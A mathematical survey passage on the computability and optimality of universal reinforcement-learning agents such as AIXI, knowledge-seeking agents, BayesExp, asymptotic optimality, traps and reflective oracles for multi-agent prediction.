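∑ over ν of w(ν | h) · ∑ over e of ν(e | h) · log2 [ν(e | h) / ξ_norm(e | h)],

where w(ν | h) is the weight that environment ν has after history h. (The normalised mixture is Leike and Hutter's choice.) The logarithm compares the prediction of a single environment with the prediction of the whole mixture. If all the environments predict the same percepts with the same probabilities, the ratio is 1 and the agent expects to learn nothing. When the mixture loses no probability, the value equals the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in.

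For environments that lose no probability, the entropy-seeking value is the information-seeking value plus the average randomness of the environments. In deterministic environments this randomness is zero, so the two agents have the same goal. But suppose that one action shows eight coin flips, which the agent already knows to be fair, and another opens a box that contains either a 0 or a 1, which the agent considers equally likely. The coin flips give eight bits of entropy every time but no information, so the entropy-seeker watches them forever. The information-seeker opens the box, which gives one bit of entropy and one bit of information, but only the first time.

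Orseau and colleagues proved that their agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and that it avoids inescapable traps. The agent also behaved as expected in their toy experiments.

### What lost probability does to curiosity

Leike and Hutter normalise the mixture because lost probability can mislead an entropy-seeking agent even without noise. In their example, two environments are equally likely and the agent looks one step ahead. After action α, the first environment returns a 0 with probability 0.1 and the second returns a 1 with probability 0.1. After action β, both return a 0 with probability 0.5. Otherwise the environment ends. Only α can reveal which environment the agent is in.

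Without normalisation, the mixture gives each of α's two percepts a probability of 0.05, and α scores

−2 × 0.05 × log2 0.05 ≈ 0.432 bits.

Action β scores −0.5 × log2 0.5 = 0.5 bits, so the agent picks β and learns nothing. With normalisation, α's two percepts each have probability 1/2 and β's single percept has probability 1. Action α then scores 1 bit and β scores 0 bits, so the agent correctly picks α.

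Normalisation can make the information-seeker choose the wrong action. The 2015 formula normalises the mixture but not the individual environments, so it compares quantities on different scales. In the same example, α scores 0.1 × log2(0.1/0.5), or about −0.23 bits, and β scores −0.5 bits. An amount of information cannot be negative, but the scores still rank the actions correctly. If β returned its 0 with certainty, however, it would score 0 and the agent would prefer it to α, the only informative action. With the unnormalised ξ, α scores 0.1 bits and β scores 0 in both cases. Leike's thesis avoids this problem by assuming that the mixture loses no probability, but this is not true of the universal mixture.

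### How hard is it to seek knowledge?

Leike and Hutter proved that, for finite horizons, both kinds of agent have Δ3 optimal policies and limit-computable ε-optimal policies. The rule about ties reduces the proof to showing that the optimal values are limit computable.

With a fixed horizon m, there are finitely many percept sequences and ways to act. The entropy-seeking value of each way to act is a finite sum of terms −p · log2 p, where p is a forecast from ξ_norm. These forecasts are positive and limit computable. Products, sums and logarithms of such numbers are also limit computable, and so is the largest of finitely many values.

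The information-seeking value contains a sum over infinitely many environments, and the published proof passes over this. An infinite sum of limit-computable numbers need not be limit computable, because however long a program runs, terms further along may still be far from their limits. Here the prior weights keep those terms small. For x between 0 and 1, x · log2 x stays between about −0.53 and 0, and ξ_norm gives each of the finitely many percept sequences a positive probability. The term for environment ν is therefore at most C · w_ν in size, where w_ν is its prior weight and C depends only on the history and the horizon. All the environments after the first N together contribute at most

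C · (w_(N+1) + w_(N+2) + …),

which shrinks to zero as N grows.

At stage k, a program can add up its current estimates for the first k environments, keeping each within the same kind of bound. Once the estimates for the first N environments have settled, the remaining estimates can change the total by only a small amount, and a larger N makes that amount arbitrarily small. The totals therefore converge, so the information-seeking value is limit computable.

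Leike warns in his thesis that this result does not carry over to an infinite horizon with discounting. A longer horizon can only increase the recursive value of rewards, but entropy can fall. In a deterministic environment, the probability p of the next percept approaches 1 as the agent learns, and the term −p · log2 p falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to about 0.14 at p = 0.9. Because entropy need not increase with the horizon, taking the limit adds a quantifier, as it does for the iterative value. This raises the bounds Leike can prove by one level, to Δ4 for optimal policies and Δ3 for ε-optimal ones.

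The extra level may be avoidable, at least for the entropy-seeker. Leike does not write out a discounted formula, but one natural choice is to multiply the expected entropy of each new percept, given the past, by its discount weight. The entropy of one percept is at most log2 of the number of possible percepts, so everything after step N adds at most that logarithm times the remaining discount weight, which again shrinks to zero. The argument about the tail of the sum then works for the horizon too, and the value stays limit computable.

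All these levels for knowledge-seekers are upper bounds, and Leike and Hutter gave no matching lower bound for either agent. In their 2015 paper, they left open whether the Δ3 bound for optimal policies can be improved, but they expected that it cannot.

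## Can an agent be approximable and still learn to act well everywhere?

A program can approximate AIXI in the limit if the agent may choose slightly suboptimal actions. But AIXI acts badly forever in some environments, and the approximation can too. The 2015 paper therefore ends with a different agent, which is limit computable and learns to act well on average in every computable environment.

### Why AIXI explores too little

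An agent that explores gives up reward now and gains only if it finds something better. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example small enough to calculate. Action 0 always yields reward 1/2. Action 1 yields 0 before some step i and 1 from then on, but the agent does not know i. It assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 always yielding 0, and probability 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each i = 0, 1, 2, .... Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9, and values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

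Always taking action 0 is worth 0.5. Trying action 1 once at the start is worth more, because it pays forever with probability 1/4 and otherwise costs only the first reward:

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875.

Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103, and another try is worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455.

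This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries action 1 again. If action 1 starts to yield reward at step 200, the agent keeps receiving 0.5 forever when it could receive 1.

Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI has this fault whatever its prior. In Leike's restatement, for every version of AIXI there is a computable environment in which its value is 1/2 below the best attainable from some step on.

A bad prior can prevent exploration altogether. Leike shows how to choose a prior that locks AIXI into almost any computable policy π. This prior puts 99% of its weight on environments that behave normally while the agent follows π but give reward 0 forever once it deviates, and leaves 1% on the original mixture. Deviating is worth at most 0.01, so AIXI follows π as long as the expected value of doing so is higher than that. Experience cannot correct the belief, because the punishing environments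 look exactly like the normal ones until the agent deviates. If π predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI does too, which is worse than random guessing. Changing the universal machine adds only a constant number of errors for a predictor based on M, but AIXI has no such guarantee.

### A standard that does not depend on the prior

AIXI is by definition optimal under its own prior, so any criticism of it needs another standard. Leike considers several. No agent can be optimal from the first step in every environment, because it has to learn which one it is in. Pareto optimality requires only that no other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. Every policy meets this standard, because any rival that chooses differently after some history does worse in at least one environment. That environment reproduces the history, then gives reward 1 forever to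 an agent that chooses as the original policy does and 0 to any other.

Performance averaged over a prior depends too much on the prior to show whether an agent acts well. Every computable policy, even doing nothing, is almost the best under some prior. Another possible criterion is low regret, which means that the total reward lost compared with the best policy becomes a vanishing fraction of the time elapsed. No agent can guarantee this in every environment. Suppose that in one environment, taking action α first gives reward 0 forever and taking β first gives reward 1 forever, and that in another environment the two are swapped. Whichever action the agent takes first, it gets reward 0 forever in one of them.

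Asymptotic optimality avoids this problem by comparing the agent with the best it could do from its present position. A policy π is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment μ, with probability 1,

(1/t) · ∑ from k = 1 to t of [V*_μ(h_k) − V^π_μ(h_k)] → 0 as t grows.

Here h_k is the history before step k, V^π_μ is the value of continuing with π, and V*_μ is the best value attainable from that history. Because only the average gap between these values must go to zero, a policy can make infinitely many bad mistakes if they become rare enough, such as only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap itself to go to zero, and Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy achieves this in all computable environments. In 2015, Leike and Hutter therefore regarded weak asymptotic optimality as the only known objective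 and non-trivial standard.

### BayesExp and its approximation

Lattimore's agent BayesExp meets the standard by adding exploration to AIXI. How long it explores depends on the effective horizon, the number of steps that contain all but a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight:

H_t(ε) = the smallest k for which Γ_(t+k)/Γ_t ≤ ε, where Γ_t = γ(t) + γ(t+1) + …

The agent also needs a sequence of thresholds ε_t that fall towards zero. At step t it proceeds as follows:

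1. It works out the most information it can expect to gain in the next H_t(ε_t) steps.
2. If this is more than ε_t, it follows the information-seeking policy for all H_t(ε_t) steps.
3. Otherwise it takes AIXI's action for one step.

The agent then starts again. It explores for a whole horizon because a large reward may lie at the end of a long path that looks worthless until the last step, and no number of shorter explorations would find it.

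BayesExp uses exactly optimal policies, and Leike can show only that it is in Δ3. Leike and Hutter replace the information-seeking policy with one within ε_t/2 of optimal, and AIXI with one within 2^(−t) of optimal. Both replacements are limit computable.

If the information value is exactly ε_t, the threshold for exploring, estimates of it can cross the threshold forever. The published proof does not deal with this case. A margin solves the problem, as it does for ties between actions. The program switches its answer to "explore" when the estimate rises above ε_t, and back to "exploit" only when it falls below ε_t/2. Between these values either answer is acceptable, provided the exploring policy is within ε_t/4 of optimal.

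The proof that the new agent still succeeds follows Lattimore's proof for BayesExp and has three parts.

The first part shows that the agent chooses well when it exploits. One term in the information value is the true environment μ's current weight times the difference between μ's predictions and the mixture's. If the total is below ε_t, that difference is at most ε_t divided by μ's weight. With probability 1 this weight stays above some positive number, so as ε_t falls, the mixture's predictions approach μ's for every policy, including those the agent is not following. The best policy under the mixture is then nearly the best in μ, and a further error of 2^(−t) vanishes in the limit.

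The second part shows that exploration becomes rare. Each phase of exploration gains at least ε_t/2 bits in expectation. If there are only B bits to gain in total, there can be at most about 2B/ε_t phases by step t, and they take up at most this fraction of the time:

2B · H_t(ε_t)/(t · ε_t).

The third part combines the other two. Because of discounting, the value at any step depends almost entirely on the next effective horizon. Since exploration is rare, nearly every step begins a horizon of near-optimal exploitation, so the average gap goes to zero.

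The limit B exists only if the prior has finite entropy, but the weights 2^(−K(ν)) in the universal mixture have infinite entropy. This is because the mixture includes a family of environments, one for each number n, whose weights fall no faster than a constant times 1/(n · log² n). Cohen, Catt and Hutter solve this problem in a later agent by using weights proportional to 2^(−(1+δ)K(ν)) for some δ > 0. A program can still approximate these weights from below when δ is rational, so the same change would work for the limit-computable agent. That agent also needs an information value without the normalisation fault in the 2015 formula.

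### Which discount functions work?

Leike and Hutter's theorem requires that H_t(ε_t)/(t · ε_t) → 0, which makes the fraction of time spent exploring vanish. For example, with geometric discounting by a factor of 0.9 and ε_t = 1/√t, the effective horizon is the smallest k for which 0.9^k ≤ 1/√t, and t · ε_t is √t.

| Step t | ε_t | Effective horizon | H_t(ε_t)/(t · ε_t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 44 steps | 0.44 |
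| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 66 steps | 0.066 |

The condition holds because the horizon grows like the logarithm of t and the denominator like its square root. But the bound is this ratio multiplied by 2B. For an agent with 100 bits to learn, the bound at step 1,000,000 is 200 × 0.066, or about 13 times the whole period, which is too large to limit anything. At a trillion steps it is about 2.6% of the period. These bounds apply to an average over the agent's prior, and the bound for a single environment is the average bound divided by that environment's prior weight.

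Some discount functions meet the condition even though their horizon grows without limit. One is γ(t) = e^(−√t)/√t, whose horizon is about 2√t · ln(1/ε). The thresholds must then fall more slowly. The ratio grows with ε_t = 1/√t but goes to zero with ε_t = t^(−1/4).

Power discounting fails because its horizon grows in proportion to t. If γ(t) = 1/t², then H_t(0.1) is about 9t, so a phase of exploration that starts at step 1,000 lasts until step 10,000, by which point it has taken up 90% of the agent's life. The agent must keep exploring like this, so the average gap never converges to zero. Harmonic discounting fails too. Leike notes that the impossibility proof covers only deterministic policies.

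Thompson sampling is randomized and needs no condition on the discount function. The agent draws an environment according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for an effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike proves that the agent's expected shortfall at step t goes to zero as t grows. He leaves open whether the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal, although Cohen and colleagues list it as such.

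### What is the guarantee worth?

Asymptotic optimality does not limit how badly an agent can behave in any finite period. For example, an agent that does nothing for a trillion steps and then switches to BayesExp is still asymptotically optimal.

The guarantee also fails if a computable rule decides when to stop the approximation, because the resulting policy is computable. The agent then receives reward 0 forever in an environment built from that policy, while the best attainable value is always 1, as in the proof that no optimal policy for AIXI is computable. Sterkenburg and Neth's doubts about approximating M therefore apply to the agent too.

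Traps are a separate problem that more computing time would not solve. In the example with α and β, an agent that makes the wrong first choice receives 0 forever, but every other policy would also receive 0 from that point, so the agent counts as optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent has to try possible traps, since one of them may lead to a large reward. Leike concludes that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal, a formulation that Toby Ord suggested.

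Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of this observation. They assume that the true environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever. Then, for any weakly asymptotically optimal agent and any event, with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent stops having regular opportunities to cause it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

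The proof uses a second environment that is identical to the true one until the agent has tried some course of action n times, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent cannot rule out this environment without trying once more. This is true for every n, so the agent tries every computable course of action infinitely often, as long as the situation where it applies keeps recurring. If one of them has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%.

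"Incapacitated" is an interpretation, since the theorem also allows that the agent stops having opportunities to destroy itself because it has reached permanent safety. Cohen and colleagues reply that an advanced agent in the real world could lose all means of destroying itself only by losing much of its ability to act. They consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk is too high. Their alternative, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who may be a human. With a bounded horizon, Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. However, it may never discover anything that the mentor would not have tried.

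The danger remains even with a stronger guarantee. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) had already introduced an agent, Inq, whose shortfall itself goes to zero in every computable environment, again with a bounded horizon. Inq explores at random, with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain. A random policy can explore infinitely often even if its probability of exploring at any one step goes to zero, for example if that probability is 1/t at step t. But because Inq meets the stronger standard, it must try even actions that it has the chance to take ever more rarely, as long as those chances keep coming.

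### Agents that model one another

Limit computability also became a standard for multi-agent theories. A Bayesian agent learns to predict another agent only if its prior gives some weight to the other's actual behavior, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet because a Bayesian agent is usually harder to compute than the environments it considers, so two such agents don't include each other in their hypotheses.

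Leike's thesis solves this with reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle answers whether a given randomised program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if that program consults the same oracle. A program could try to contradict the oracle by asking whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above one half, and then doing the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering yes or no with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the definition allows either answer when the probability equals p. If a program may fail to halt, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs.

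The original existence proof did not show how to approximate such an oracle. Leike developed a sketch by Fallenstein into a proof that a limit-computable one exists. Programs with access to this oracle can compute a class of policies that includes all computable policies and the Bayesian agents that reason about the class. The class therefore has a grain of truth and is limit computable.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) extend the oracle from two output symbols to any finite number and correct an earlier treatment of the grain of truth problem by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein. They prove that some limit-computable strategies based on Thompson sampling work in every computable game, even if the players do not know its rules. With these strategies, for every ε > 0, the probability that a player's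 strategy is within ε of the best response to the others goes to 1. They use Thompson sampling because ordinary Bayesian players in an unknown game may explore too little, as AIXI does.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, which can make cooperation rational in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. The paper's main guarantees are about consistent mutual prediction and convergence to a new kind of equilibrium. Separate proofs by Leike and by Wyeth and colleagues show that suitable oracles are limit computable.

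Reflective oracles also change what is possible in pure prediction. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, points out that adding an ordinary deterministic oracle only moves the computability gap between M and its forecasts to a higher level. With a reflective oracle, the universal predictor belongs to the class it learns, and a program with the oracle can calculate its forecasts to any accuracy. This is consistent with Sterkenburg's proof that there is no best limit-computable predictor, because programs that use one fixed reflective oracle produce only some of the limit-computable predictors.

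The reflective predictor can also learn the pattern that M may miss, in which every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits need not follow any computable rule. Kusum considers a hypothesis that predicts the copied bits with certainty and uses the predictor's own forecasts for the rest. This hypothesis belongs to the class, so the predictor's total loss relative to it stays below a constant. All of that loss comes from the copied bits, so the probability the predictor gives to each correct copy approaches 1.
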